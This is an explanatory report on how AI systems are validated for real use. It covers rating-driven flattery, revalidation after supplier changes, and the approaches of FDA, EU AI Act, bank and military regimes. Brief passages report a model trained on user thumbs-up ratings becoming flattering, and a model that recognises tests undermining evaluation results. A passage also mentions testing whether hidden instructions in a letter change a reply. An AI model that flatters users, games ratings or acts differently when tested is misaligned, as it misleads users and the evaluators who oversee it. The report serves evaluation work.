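
Thumbs-up ratings were a poor check for flattery and probably also helped cause it. OpenAI had added users' ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery under control. Its release process also had no test for flattery.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar problem with ratings of Claude. They analysed 1.5 million conversations for signs that the AI could distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users sent messages the AI had drafted and later told it they regretted doing so, but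 any rating they had given at the time would not reflect that regret.

Ratings also come from an unrepresentative group of users. A participant at NIST's workshops warned that users ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to how common a problem is, but they can be strong evidence that one exists, as with Anthropic's server bugs. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that the system met the user's need, because a teacher can like a quiz that contains a mistake, and the pupils who learn the mistake can't rate it.

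### Why validation results expire

Validation applies to a particular version of a system, used by particular people in a particular setting, and all three can change. NIST calls evaluation results "time-bound" and wants reports to explain how the results' applicability may change. In medicine, *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* describes validation as a "snapshot", and *From bedside to bench*, a review of clinical AI, argues that no tool can ever be considered fully validated, because patients and care practices change.

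Users change as they come to trust a system and as new people arrive. New teachers may never have written a quiz without a chatbot, which makes it harder for them to see what a quiz is missing. The setting can change too. If the hospital lost two doctors, the program would sort patients as accurately as before, but patients marked urgent might wait longer.

Changes by the supplier are harder to see. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool in spring 2026 to three changes, none of which replaced the underlying model:

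- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the tool's default reasoning effort to make it faster. Users found it less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it repeatedly, which made the tool forgetful until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to write shorter answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

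A customer who had validated the tool in February and recorded only the model's name would have had no reason to think the result was out of date. Anthropic now plans to use broader tests, more gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release. These steps should catch more faults, but a customer may have needs that the supplier's tests don't cover.

### What should trigger revalidation?

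Rao and colleagues list how validation relates to MLOps monitoring as an open question, along with how often to re-evaluate a system and when to stop. Since a full trial takes too long to repeat after every update, a school could start with a quick check and run a new trial only if the check's result or the nature of the change justified one.

| Event | First response | Reason to run a new trial |
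|---|---|---|
| **The supplier changes the model, its instructions or its default settings** | Rerun the automated tests | The answers differ enough to affect how teachers use them |
| **A new group starts using the system** | Compare its results with those of earlier users | The group has different skills or needs |
| **The school wants to use the system for a new task** | Don't apply the old result to that task | The task matters enough to need evidence |
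| **Input drift passes the alarm level** | Check some recent answers by hand | Answers or outcomes have become worse |
| **People check or overrule the system less often** | Find out whether more errors are getting through | More errors are getting through |
| **There is a serious incident or a cluster of similar complaints** | Investigate the cases | The cause could affect other people |
| **The review date in the original report arrives** | List what has changed since the trial | Nobody can show that the changes are harmless |

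Teachers may reasonably check less if the chatbot has improved. The school could find out whether they are missing more errors by continuing the planted-error test on a small scale. Suppose each of its 40 teachers receives one planted error a month, and the school accepts a 10% miss rate but investigates if teachers miss eight or more errors. If the true rate is still 10%, the school has about a 4% chance each month of investigating unnecessarily. If the rate has risen to 25%, the school has an 82% chance of noticing in the first month.

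However, even if nothing had changed, the school would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over 12 months. After an alarm, it should therefore run a second check before deciding whether to remove the chatbot. The school would also need the same safeguards for teachers and pupils as in the original trial.

The events in the table are useful only if the school hears about them. Its contract could require the supplier to announce changes to models, instructions and defaults, and to keep the old version available while the school tests the new one. (Some organisations also have legal duties to monitor their systems.)

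### What to record without putting people under surveillance

The school could not tell from input logs and response times that its teachers had stopped checking, but recording every keystroke would intrude on them. Schwartz and colleagues, whose method ends with a monitoring stage, recommend collecting only the data needed, keeping the intrusion in proportion to the risk, and using the data only for the stated purpose.

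The school could learn a good deal from a short list of records:

- the dates of changes to the model, its instructions and its settings
- the type of task and the year group, without the full conversation
- the share of drafts that teachers edited or rejected, as a total for each department
- the number of planted errors that teachers missed
- the time teachers spend on quizzes, from an occasional survey
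- mistakes that pupils and parents report

The last item matters because pupils and parents leave no trace in the chatbot's logs.

Evaluators also need to know whether 20 missed errors came from 20 teachers or from one. They could give each teacher a random code, replace the codes every term and show the head only the totals. Totals can still identify people in a department of two, so the school would have to combine small departments. Rao and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off between privacy and detail, and cite a warning that timestamps and activity records can help identify a user even without a name.

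Anthropic faced this trade-off when server bugs caused faulty answers. Its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made those answers harder to find and reproduce. Loosening the controls for everyone would sacrifice a lot of privacy for faster repairs. Anthropic instead asks users to report bad answers, and is developing tools to investigate those reports without weakening privacy.

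Sharma and colleagues instead used software to group similar conversations and summarize each group, so they could study patterns without reading raw conversations. The method is promising for finding needs that nobody thought to measure. But it examines one conversation at a time, so it can detect that a user has acted on bad advice only if the user mentions it in that conversation.

### Do telemetry and experiments already amount to validation?

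A product manager could reasonably argue that a product with good telemetry (automatic records of how people use it) doesn't need validation trials. *Practitioners guide to MLOps* (Salama, Kazmierczak and Schut, 2021) includes online experiments among the basic capabilities of MLOps. These experiments randomly assign real customers doing their own work, and can include far more people than any school could recruit. A trial in which 40 teachers edit quizzes with planted errors looks small and artificial by comparison.

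Even people who want more field trials accept part of this argument. Schwartz and Waters compare most AI evaluation to clinical trials and want something closer to the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale. They cite smartphone telemetry as a good precedent, since it revealed patterns that studies of individual users had missed, and researchers linked heavy phone use to poorer sleep and attention.

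That example also shows the weakness in the product manager's argument. Researchers could use screen time to learn about people's needs only once they had linked it to sleep and attention. Suppose a chatbot company gives each of two versions to 100,000 users, and 72% of ratings are positive for the new version, compared with 70% for the old one. With one rating per user, the difference is precise to within about 0.4 points. Adding another million users still would not show whether children learn more, because the test measures only ratings. OpenAI's A/B test had real users and a comparison group, but its result was still misleading.

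An A/B test also shows which version did better, but not whether either is good enough. If teachers miss 30% of errors with one version and 35% with the other, the first is better, but both exceed a limit of 15%. The result is usually an average over all the supplier's customers, so an update that helps most of them could make things worse for one school. Many experiments end within weeks, too soon to detect slow effects such as lost skills.

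Schwartz and Waters add that a correct answer may still need a lot of checking or rework. Usage data can make this extra work look like success, because a teacher who spends an hour repairing a quiz may send the chatbot more messages than one who was happy with the first draft.

These objections apply to what companies usually measure, and they don't rule out validation with MLOps tools. A hospital could use its release software to switch the triage program on and off in randomly chosen weeks, and its logs to record how long urgent patients wait for a doctor. If the hospital had set an acceptable waiting time beforehand and checked for harm to other patients, the experiment would be validation, and probably better than a small trial with actors.

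## What do regulators and the military require as validation?

The hospital would be running that experiment by choice. US medical device law places most of its duties on the company that makes a triage program, not on the hospital that uses it, and the company can often meet them without measuring how long patients wait for a doctor. European AI suppliers, US banks and the US military each follow different rules.

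| | US medical devices | EU high-risk AI | US banks | US military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What someone must show** | The device is safe and effective for its intended use, or equivalent to one already on sale | The system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the law's other requirements | The model performs as expected, and the bank knows its limits | The system meets its specifications and works for typical troops |
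| **Whose need counts** | Patients and the people who use the device | Users, as the supplier describes the purpose, within rules on health, safety and rights | The bank | The units that will use it |
| **Who provides the evidence** | The manufacturer, for a regulator to review | The supplier, sometimes with an outside assessor | The bank, using people independent enough to object | The developer and programme office, then operational testers |
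| **When** | Before sale, with some monitoring afterwards | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | Usually before first use, with monitoring afterwards | During development and before full fielding |
| **After a change** | A new submission for significant changes, unless an agreed plan covers them | A new assessment after a substantial modification | The bank decides, according to the risk | More testing, but few fixed triggers for AI |

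### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has long separated software verification from validation. In its 2002 guidance on software, verification means checking that the output of each development phase meets that phase's requirements. Validation also covers whether the specifications match users' needs and the device's intended uses, which is where the triage program's contract would have failed.

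FDA's quality rules made validation a legal duty for many devices. Validation had to include "testing of production units under actual or simulated use conditions". *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an FDA draft guidance, repeats this requirement. The word "simulated" is broad enough that a company could have nurses work through written cases in a meeting room, without learning how they use the program during a real shift. In February 2026, FDA replaced most of these rules with ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems, which also requires design validation.

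In the draft guidance, FDA also advises companies not to use "validation" in their submissions in the machine learning sense, to refer to training and tuning. It places that work under "development" and reserves "test data" for data that companies use in verification and validation.

In 2017, FDA adopted international guidance that divides clinical evidence into three parts. First, the company shows that the program's output has a real connection with the patient's condition. Second, it shows that the software turns inputs into accurate outputs, which the guidance calls "analytical validation", although ISO would probably call much of it verification. Third, in "clinical validation", it shows that using the output achieves the intended purpose among the intended patients, in the course of their care. For this third part, companies can rely on measures such as the share of urgent patients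 that a program correctly flags, which they can often calculate from old records instead of running a trial in the emergency department.

Most devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under the draft guidance, an AI device can be equivalent to a device without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Because the older product is the standard of comparison, if its maker never showed that patients saw a doctor sooner, the new device's maker may not have to either. FDA also generally doesn't check compliance with its quality rules during a 510(k) review, so it may not see the company's full validation records until an inspection.

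FDA's draft guidance recommends that companies describe the context of use, including who will use the device, what training they have, where they work, how much of the job the device automates and how its output fits into care. "Users" includes patients, caregivers and the administrators who decide how to deploy the device. A reviewer could then see whether the triage program's mark goes to a nurse or straight to a doctor. This description doesn't show that the workflow succeeds, although the draft also has an appendix on evaluating usability.

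The draft isn't binding, and FDA has been slow to finish it. Michelle Tarver, head of the agency's device centre, told a conference that the agency planned a final version and that companies should validate AI in the intended use population, MedTech Dive reported. The final version is on FDA's "B-list" of guidance that it will publish if resources allow.

#### Changes agreed in advance

A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission, but the maker of an AI model may want to retrain it every few months. FDA therefore lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and what could go wrong. The company can then make each covered change without a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's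 *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that the device must remain safe and effective, and that plans include performance requirements and rules for labelling changes or notifying people about them.

The triage program's supplier might get approval to retrain the model once a year on recent patients if each retrained version catches at least 95% of urgent patients in a new set of records and raises no more false alarms than the original. The plan would not cover selling the program to families for use at home, because both the users and the setting would be new.

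The plan has to compare each version with a fixed standard. Suppose the supplier only had to show that each version's detection rate for urgent patients was at most one percentage point below the previous version's. A program that started at 96% could then fall to 91% after five updates without failing a check.

Change control plans make updates faster and require a company to choose its tests before it sees the results. But the tests will mostly measure the model's output, because a company can't rerun a study with nurses for every update. An update that keeps the same accuracy but changes how often nurses see an urgent mark could still affect how much attention they give it.

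### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has detailed testing rules for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, credit scoring or the triage of emergency patients. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by existing EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices. The school's quiz-writing chatbot would probably not be covered by these rules, but it might be if teachers also used it to mark pupils' work.

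Article 9, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently for their intended purpose". The provider (the Act's term for the supplier) must test the system before release, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the purpose. Setting the thresholds in advance prevents a provider from choosing a pass mark to fit its results. The hospital's requirement of 95% on 5,000 records would fit this description.

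However, the provider also defines the intended purpose. If the triage program's instructions state that it "identifies patients who may need urgent attention", a test on old records is relevant evidence. If they state that it "shortens the wait for urgent patients", the provider needs to measure waits. A cautious company will choose the first wording because it makes the evidence much easier to produce. The company still can't ignore what nurses will obviously do with the program, because the Act also requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse.

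The word "validation" does not reliably show where the Act requires validation in the TEVV sense. Article 10 sets quality criteria for "training, validation and testing data sets", where "validation" has its machine learning meaning.

#### Testing in real conditions

Article 9 permits testing in real-world conditions but doesn't require it. According to SpringLex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*, a provider that chooses such a test must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority covering the test's aims, methods, location, participants and duration. The Act normally requires informed consent and limits a test to six months, which can be extended once by another six. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These safeguards resemble those for research on human subjects, and the rules would allow the trial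 with nurses that the hospital needed.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this option, which had covered only the listed uses, to AI in many products under EU safety laws. Member states may also allow similar tests for AI in other products, such as machinery and aircraft. By 2 August 2027, each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox running, either its own or one shared with other states, where companies can develop and test systems under supervision.

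The provider usually judges its own compliance. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. For products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant safety law, which may require an outside body. Some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid using an outside body by following harmonised standards, European standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply. The manufacturer can use that option for an AI product only if the standards it follows, or the EU's own common specifications, cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

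After release, the provider must run a post-market monitoring system. SpringLex's *Article 9 Risk management system* defines this as all the provider's work to collect and review experience from use, to find out whether it needs to correct or prevent problems. The EU originally planned a compulsory template for the monitoring plan but dropped it in July 2026 to give providers more flexibility. The European Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A provider could therefore satisfy much of this duty with ordinary MLOps records, or go further and study what nurses do.

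Some organisations that use high-risk AI, including public bodies, must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. They have to identify who might be affected and how. This covers people who never use the system, who get much less attention under the other three regimes, but it assesses expected harm and does not measure results.

#### When the rules apply

Little of this is compulsory yet. The requirements for the listed uses should have applied from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. The official reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. (General-purpose models have separate duties.)

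Apart from its ban on prohibited practices, the Act applies to systems already on sale by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under these rules, a company that starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 could keep selling the same model for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, even if the applicants and the jobs changed completely. If it redesigned the tool to fix a weakness, it would have to comply in full.

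This rule protects companies from having to recertify old products, but it also gives them a reason to leave a flawed design unchanged. The duty also depends on changes to the system, not on changes in its users or setting.

For systems that do fall under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. This exception resembles the FDA's change control plans.

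### Banks

US bank regulators have replaced their 2011 guidance on model validation, including the version known as SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), dated 17 April. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) sent the new guidance to national banks in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The regulators still describe validation as checking whether a model performs as expected, and they add an assessment of its reliability and limits. It has three components:

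- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the tests from development.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's output with what later happened, in light of the model's objectives and business use.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change.

Outcomes analysis is unusually direct because it compares a model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 5% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank should see about 500 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 43, so 600 defaults would be strong evidence against the model. In practice, a recession makes many people default together, so a bank that saw 600 defaults would have to work out whether the model had ranked its customers badly or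 the economy had got worse for everyone.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. In an urgent case, a bank may use the model before validating it if it tells the people concerned about the limitations and adds controls, such as a cap on how much it relies on the model. The regulators also expect "effective challenge" from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The regulators have become less strict about where in the bank these experts work and now put more emphasis on the rigour of the review.

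The regulators put the bank's needs first. They define model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences" and hardly mention borrowers. A bank could use a credit model that predicts defaults accurately and still refuse many people who would have repaid. The bank loses a little interest on each refusal, while the applicant may be unable to buy a house. Fair-lending laws address discrimination, but a bank can validate a model under this guidance without consulting applicants.

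The bank is also responsible for models it buys. Even if a vendor keeps its code and data secret, the regulators expect the bank, or an outside party, to validate the product and use outcomes to check that it "remain[s] fit for purpose". Under a similar rule, hospitals would have had to test Epic's sepsis model on their own patients before relying on it.

No particular change to a model automatically requires a new validation. The timing of validation depends on the model's purpose, how often and how much it changes, and practical limits such as missing data. A bank that extends a model to a new use should consider extra analysis, since a sound model can become risky when people misuse it.

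The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the regulators say they will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. It therefore sets no specific validation standard for a bank's chatbot, although the regulators expect the bank to control the chatbot's risks. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask the public for information about generative AI and AI agents.

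### The US military

The US military has two main kinds of test, which correspond fairly closely to verification and validation. Engineers check a system against its technical specifications in developmental testing, and troops use it in operational testing. Federal law has long defined operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. Equipment is effective if a unit can accomplish its mission with it. Suitability includes reliability, training and maintenance.

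Suppose the Army buys software that finds vehicles in drone images. A developmental test might check that the software finds 90% of the vehicles in 10,000 stored images. In an operational test, ordinary soldiers would use it in a field exercise with smoke, decoys and a bad radio link. Testers would record whether the unit found the enemy sooner and whether the soldiers noticed when the software was wrong.

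The law has normally required major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before going into full production. An assessment based only on simulation, computer models or documents doesn't count, and the contractor's employees mostly have to stay out of the test. None of the other three regimes has as firm a rule that typical users must try the product first.

Much military software now takes a different route, the Software Acquisition Pathway, which the Defense Department created in 2020 so that programmes could release software in small, frequent steps. The test strategy must cover both developmental criteria and operational effectiveness. At least once a year, users also assess whether the software has improved their work enough to justify its cost. This assessment continues after release and is close to validation.

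In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the pathway gives enough direction to teams that buy AI. They made up two programmes and traced each through the planning documents it would need. One used AI to combine images, radar and intercepted signals and recommend targets to a human operator. The other was a conventional flight planner, included for comparison. For each of five concerns, they judged whether official documents gave the AI programme explicit, partial or no direction.

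| Concern | Direction for the AI programme | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Data and data rights** | Partial | No minimum content on the origin of training data or the quality of its labels |
| **Testing and evaluation** | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in supplementary documents |
| **Cybersecurity and traceability** | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
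| **Managing the system over its life** | Partial | No standard triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| **Human oversight** | Partial | No required plan or review point |

The one "explicit" rating depends on teams finding the right documents. The core instructions call for continuous, automated testing but are less specific about systems whose results vary. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides the advice on setting statistical criteria and mapping the conditions in which a system works. A team that missed this advice could test the targeting system as if it were the flight planner, for which the ordinary rules were generally enough.

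Changes to a model are a bigger problem. A 2025 government-wide purchasing memo supports contracts that require continued testing, rollback to an earlier version if necessary, and performance standards for each new version, but it sets no threshold for drift or retraining. Lugo and Davis warn that a team might treat a retrained model as a routine software update and skip the checks it needs. They recommend an AI branch of the pathway that would require teams to specify during planning what triggers retraining, rollback and renewed approval.

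The study's ratings are one analyst's judgements about imaginary programmes, based on documents collected in November 2025, and they cover only the planning phase. "Explicit" means that a team can find clear written instructions, so the ratings don't show how well real programmes test their AI. Because a team can't follow a rule that doesn't exist, the study is better evidence of gaps in the instructions.

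Operational testing checks whether a system meets the unit's needs. Software errors could also seriously harm civilians near a target, but protecting them falls largely to other rules, including legal reviews of weapons and the department's ethical principles for AI. Lugo and Davis found that the pathway had no fixed way to confirm, before development begins, that operators could oversee and override the system.

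### ISO/IEC standards on testing AI

These four regimes leave most test methods to the organisations that run the tests. ISO and IEC have tried to fill that gap. Their 2020 technical report ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 added guidance on AI to a series on software testing. It covers problems such as how to test a system when nobody can specify the right output for every input. SC 42, their joint subcommittee on AI, has since been developing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, with parts on verification and validation and on red teaming.

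Other standards cover parts of validation. ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure and report the performance of classifiers. A supplier that followed it would probably have reported the triage program's 1,500 false alarms along with the 96%, since the standard covers measures of both kinds of error. ISO/IEC 25059 lists the qualities an AI system can have, which helps people write requirements. ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems, includes a "continuous validation" process to check that a system still performs acceptably in use.

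These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, as an FDA regulation did with ISO 13485. They can make results easier to compare, but they can't determine what performance a hospital should accept. Two suppliers could follow the same standard and report very different numbers of false alarms, and the hospital would still have to decide how many its nurses could handle.

### Where verification takes the place of validation

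All four regimes tie the evidence to an intended use, so a good score on a general benchmark would not be enough for any of them. They all expect some attention to the system after release, and they all vary the amount of evidence with the risk. They also all let organisations substitute verification for validation in some cases:

- **Medical devices.** FDA's older quality rules required companies to validate design changes "or where appropriate verify" them. Under a change control plan, an update can go out once it passes tests that the company and FDA agreed in advance.
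- **EU high-risk AI.** A provider that follows the relevant harmonised standards gets a presumption that its system meets the legal requirements those standards cover. Meeting a written specification then counts as meeting the law, unless an authority shows otherwise.
- **Banks.** For models that it considers immaterial, a bank may need only to list them and monitor their performance and use. Even for more important models, outcomes analysis can include tests on past data from the development stage.
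- **The military.** Frequent software releases depend heavily on automated tests, which suit the flight planner better than the targeting system.

This is reasonable. If FDA required a new trial with nurses before each small correction, patients would wait for fixes that almost certainly help them. A supplier also can't try its product in every hospital that might buy it.

The substitution is safest when somebody validates the system locally afterwards. Bank regulators expect banks to do this, and the military does it itself in operational testing. Device law and the AI Act rely mainly on the supplier, who knows the product well but not the local conditions in which it is used.

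## Can a general-purpose model be validated, and by whom?

A general-purpose model can be validated for a specific use only after someone chooses that use. Its developer may not know whether the next customer is a hospital, a bank or a school, whereas the supplier of a triage program at least knows that its customers are hospitals.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit focused on advanced AI safety, explained the difficulty to NIST by comparing general-purpose models with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The classifier takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, and people understand its risks well. A general-purpose model has much looser limits on its inputs and outputs, so it is hard to list in advance everything evaluators should test.

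The knowledge needed for validation is also split between organisations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "upstream" information, about how the developer built the model, from "downstream" information, about what happens when people use it. The organisation that deploys the model holds most of the downstream information, if anyone has collected it.

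Suppose a developer sells one model to a school, where teachers use it to draft quizzes, and to a bank, where clerks use it to draft replies to complaints. The developer can inspect the training data but has never seen either customer's work. The school and the bank know what they need, but they don't know what data the model was trained on or what changed in last week's update.

### Validating only the deployed system

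On the strictest view, nobody can validate the model itself, only the school's quiz tool and the bank's complaints tool. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) comes close to this view, warning that tests of a model alone leave out its users, the changes customers make to it and the organisation around it. Regulators who rely on them may therefore misjudge where harm arises. A new prompt or extra training can make the same model behave very differently on what looks like the same task.

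The same behaviour can have different consequences in different uses. Suppose the model tends to accept whatever people tell it. If a teacher types the wrong year for a treaty, the error appears in the quiz question. If a customer writes to the bank that someone promised a refund, the draft reply apologises and confirms the promise. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) makes a similar point about fairness, that a model which seems fair in one use may harm people in another.

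Kalkar and colleagues want independent evaluators to apply this view strictly. Each finding would cover one version of one service, with stated users, uses and exclusions, and would not automatically extend to another workplace or group of users. Many governments also regulate by use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that evaluation duties in those jurisdictions apply to systems in particular applications rather than to models with particular capabilities.

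The strict view is right as a matter of definition, but it leaves nobody responsible for some serious risks. Validating the model against customers' needs would not cover a criminal using it to plan an attack, and neither the school nor the bank could test for this. The developer also has to make the release decision before any customer has deployed the model.

### Validating a bounded claim

People who work on severe risks therefore often test a narrow claim about the model, such as "this model gives an untrained person little extra help in making a biological weapon". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo Research is an evaluator, so it would gain work from this. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats outside evaluations as additional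 evidence for claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

A threat scenario specifies much of what a general-purpose model lacks: who is using the model, what they are trying to do, and which outcome the public wants to avoid. Testing a model against such a scenario is close to validation, even though the use it describes is unintended. Testing a model against a usage policy, such as a list of requests it must refuse, is verification, and someone still has to check whether the policy forbids the right things.

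The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Suppose 100 novices with a search engine attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, and 10 succeed. Of another 100 who also have the model, 16 succeed. The model seems to add 6 percentage points to the success rate, but the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 15. The developer couldn't claim that the model adds nothing, or even less than 10 points. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 3 to 9, which would support the claim that the model adds less than 10 points.

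The claim also has to match what the test measures. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) shows how people use scores on GPQA, a respected set of science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning. Even a sound claim about biological weapons may be of little use to a bank that wants to know whether the model gets the bank's fees right.

The appropriate way of running the model depends on the claim too. For a threat scenario, evaluators look for the best performance anyone could get from the model, because a determined attacker will keep trying. They call this capability elicitation, and may rewrite the prompts many times. A teacher who drafts a quiz late on Sunday night will not do that, so the school needs to know how the model performs with ordinary prompts. (A model that recognises the test can undermine either result.)

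### Carrying evidence from one use to another

A customer could also combine the developer's evidence with its own. Suppose the developer reports that the model gets 2% of factual questions wrong. The share of facts that are still wrong after a person has checked them is

r = e × m

where *e* is the share the model gets wrong and *m* is the share of those errors that people miss. If teachers miss 35% of errors, as in the school's first trial, 0.7% of the facts in its quizzes will be wrong. If the bank's clerks compare every figure with the customer's account and miss only 5%, the bank's rate will be 0.1%. But a bank that sends 100,000 letters a month with three facts in each would still send out about 300 wrong facts.

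The least reliable figure is *e*, because the developer measured it on its own questions. The model may never have seen the bank's list of fees. If it gets 10% of those facts wrong, the bank will send 1,500 errors a month instead of 300. Each customer therefore needs to check a sample of its own material. If the school checked 300 drafted questions and found seven wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%, so it could match the developer's 2% or be twice that.

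Evidence from a similar system might save some of this work. In the NIST white paper *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024) propose this for systems too dangerous or expensive to test directly. Engineers first assess how critical the system is, then look for a similar but safer system, called a proxy. They test whether the two behave alike, write "misuse cases" in which things go wrong, and run those cases.

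Engineers look for the proxy by comparing systems on physical environment, purpose, operational characteristics, algorithms and development techniques. In the white paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner is a proxy for a driverless car because both have to avoid obstacles. The example shows how heavily the choice of proxy depends on the ratings. Laplante and colleagues give the vacuum cleaner the same score for human risk as the car, 9 out of 9, which would make it a poor choice for safe testing. The two differ only in their social consequences, and even their programming language is the same.

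Testing for similarity is also limited because engineers can compare the car and the vacuum cleaner only in situations that are safe to stage with the car. Similar behavior there doesn't prove that they would behave alike in dangerous situations. Laplante and colleagues accept that a proxy probably won't cover everything and that equivalent training data may be impossible to find. They see their list of characteristics as a starting point.

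The list would be misleading for the school and the bank. Their tools use the same model, so they match on algorithms and development techniques, but the list omits users' skills and how users check the output. A trial at another school with similar teachers would be better evidence for the school than anything from the bank.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers the same reasoning in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its example, a hospital tool has the same model and safety features as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe. This change is worrying for validation because the interface is the part that doctors see. If the old tool showed its confidence in each diagnosis and the new one doesn't,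 doctors may stop questioning it. The paper warns that analogies weaken as the design or the context changes.

All three approaches are useful to the two customers, but for different purposes.

| | The school's quiz tool | The bank's complaints tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Validate the deployed system** | Measure how many errors reach pupils | Measure how many wrong promises reach customers |
| **Test a bounded claim** | The developer tests accuracy on questions at the right exam level | The developer tests whether instructions hidden in a letter can change the reply |
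| **Carry evidence over** | Use a trial from a similar school, then check a local sample | Combine the clerks' miss rate with an error rate from the bank's own letters |

### What companies told NIST

The Frontier Model Forum, which has a stake in how TEVV work is divided, commented on NIST's 2025 outline for a TEVV standard. It asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI, in an appendix that would draw on practices from the Forum's own technical reports. It also asked NIST to distinguish models from systems, since companies usually add safeguards to a model before they deploy it.

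The forum accepted that some risks depend on context and "can only be meaningfully evaluated at the application layer", meaning in the finished product. This is a significant concession from a body that represents model developers, though also a convenient one, because it leaves part of the evaluation to their customers.

TechNet (2025), a lobbying group of technology executives, praised NIST for not prescribing particular methods, since these would have bound its members. But some of its requests would add work. It asked for adversarial testing as a core part of the standard, monitoring after release, and a library of metrics for organisations to choose from. It also recommended referring to established guidance such as the bank regulators' SR 11-7. The replacement for SR 11-7 excludes generative AI, so it wouldn't cover the bank's complaints tool.

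Hugging Face asked for advice on evaluating components from opaque supply chains. It also wanted TEVV results to build on model cards, short documents that describe a model and its limits, and wanted investment in shared, open testing tools. Hugging Face hosts public models and evaluation tools, so it would benefit from both, but so would a school that can't afford its own testing tools. None of the three said who should validate the finished product.

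### Who should do the work?

*Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), which is about AI that infers what people think or feel, divides responsibility among three parties. The model's provider records the conditions and limits of its evidence, whoever builds the application defines what it is supposed to measure, and the organisation that deploys it validates it for the specific use. Evidence about the model and validation of the use "answer different questions; neither substitutes for the other". Outside reviewers can check the work, but this doesn't make up for missing evidence or relieve the three parties of their main responsibility.

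That division would suit the bank, which already employs people to validate models. The school has no such staff, but several schools that buy the same tool could share one trial and then each check a small sample of their own quizzes.

Developers have the best access to their models but also the strongest interest in a good result. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, considers assessments with little independence useful for finding and managing risks inside a company. For checks that outsiders can trust, it favors assessors who are reasonably disinterested in the outcome (CDT, 2025).

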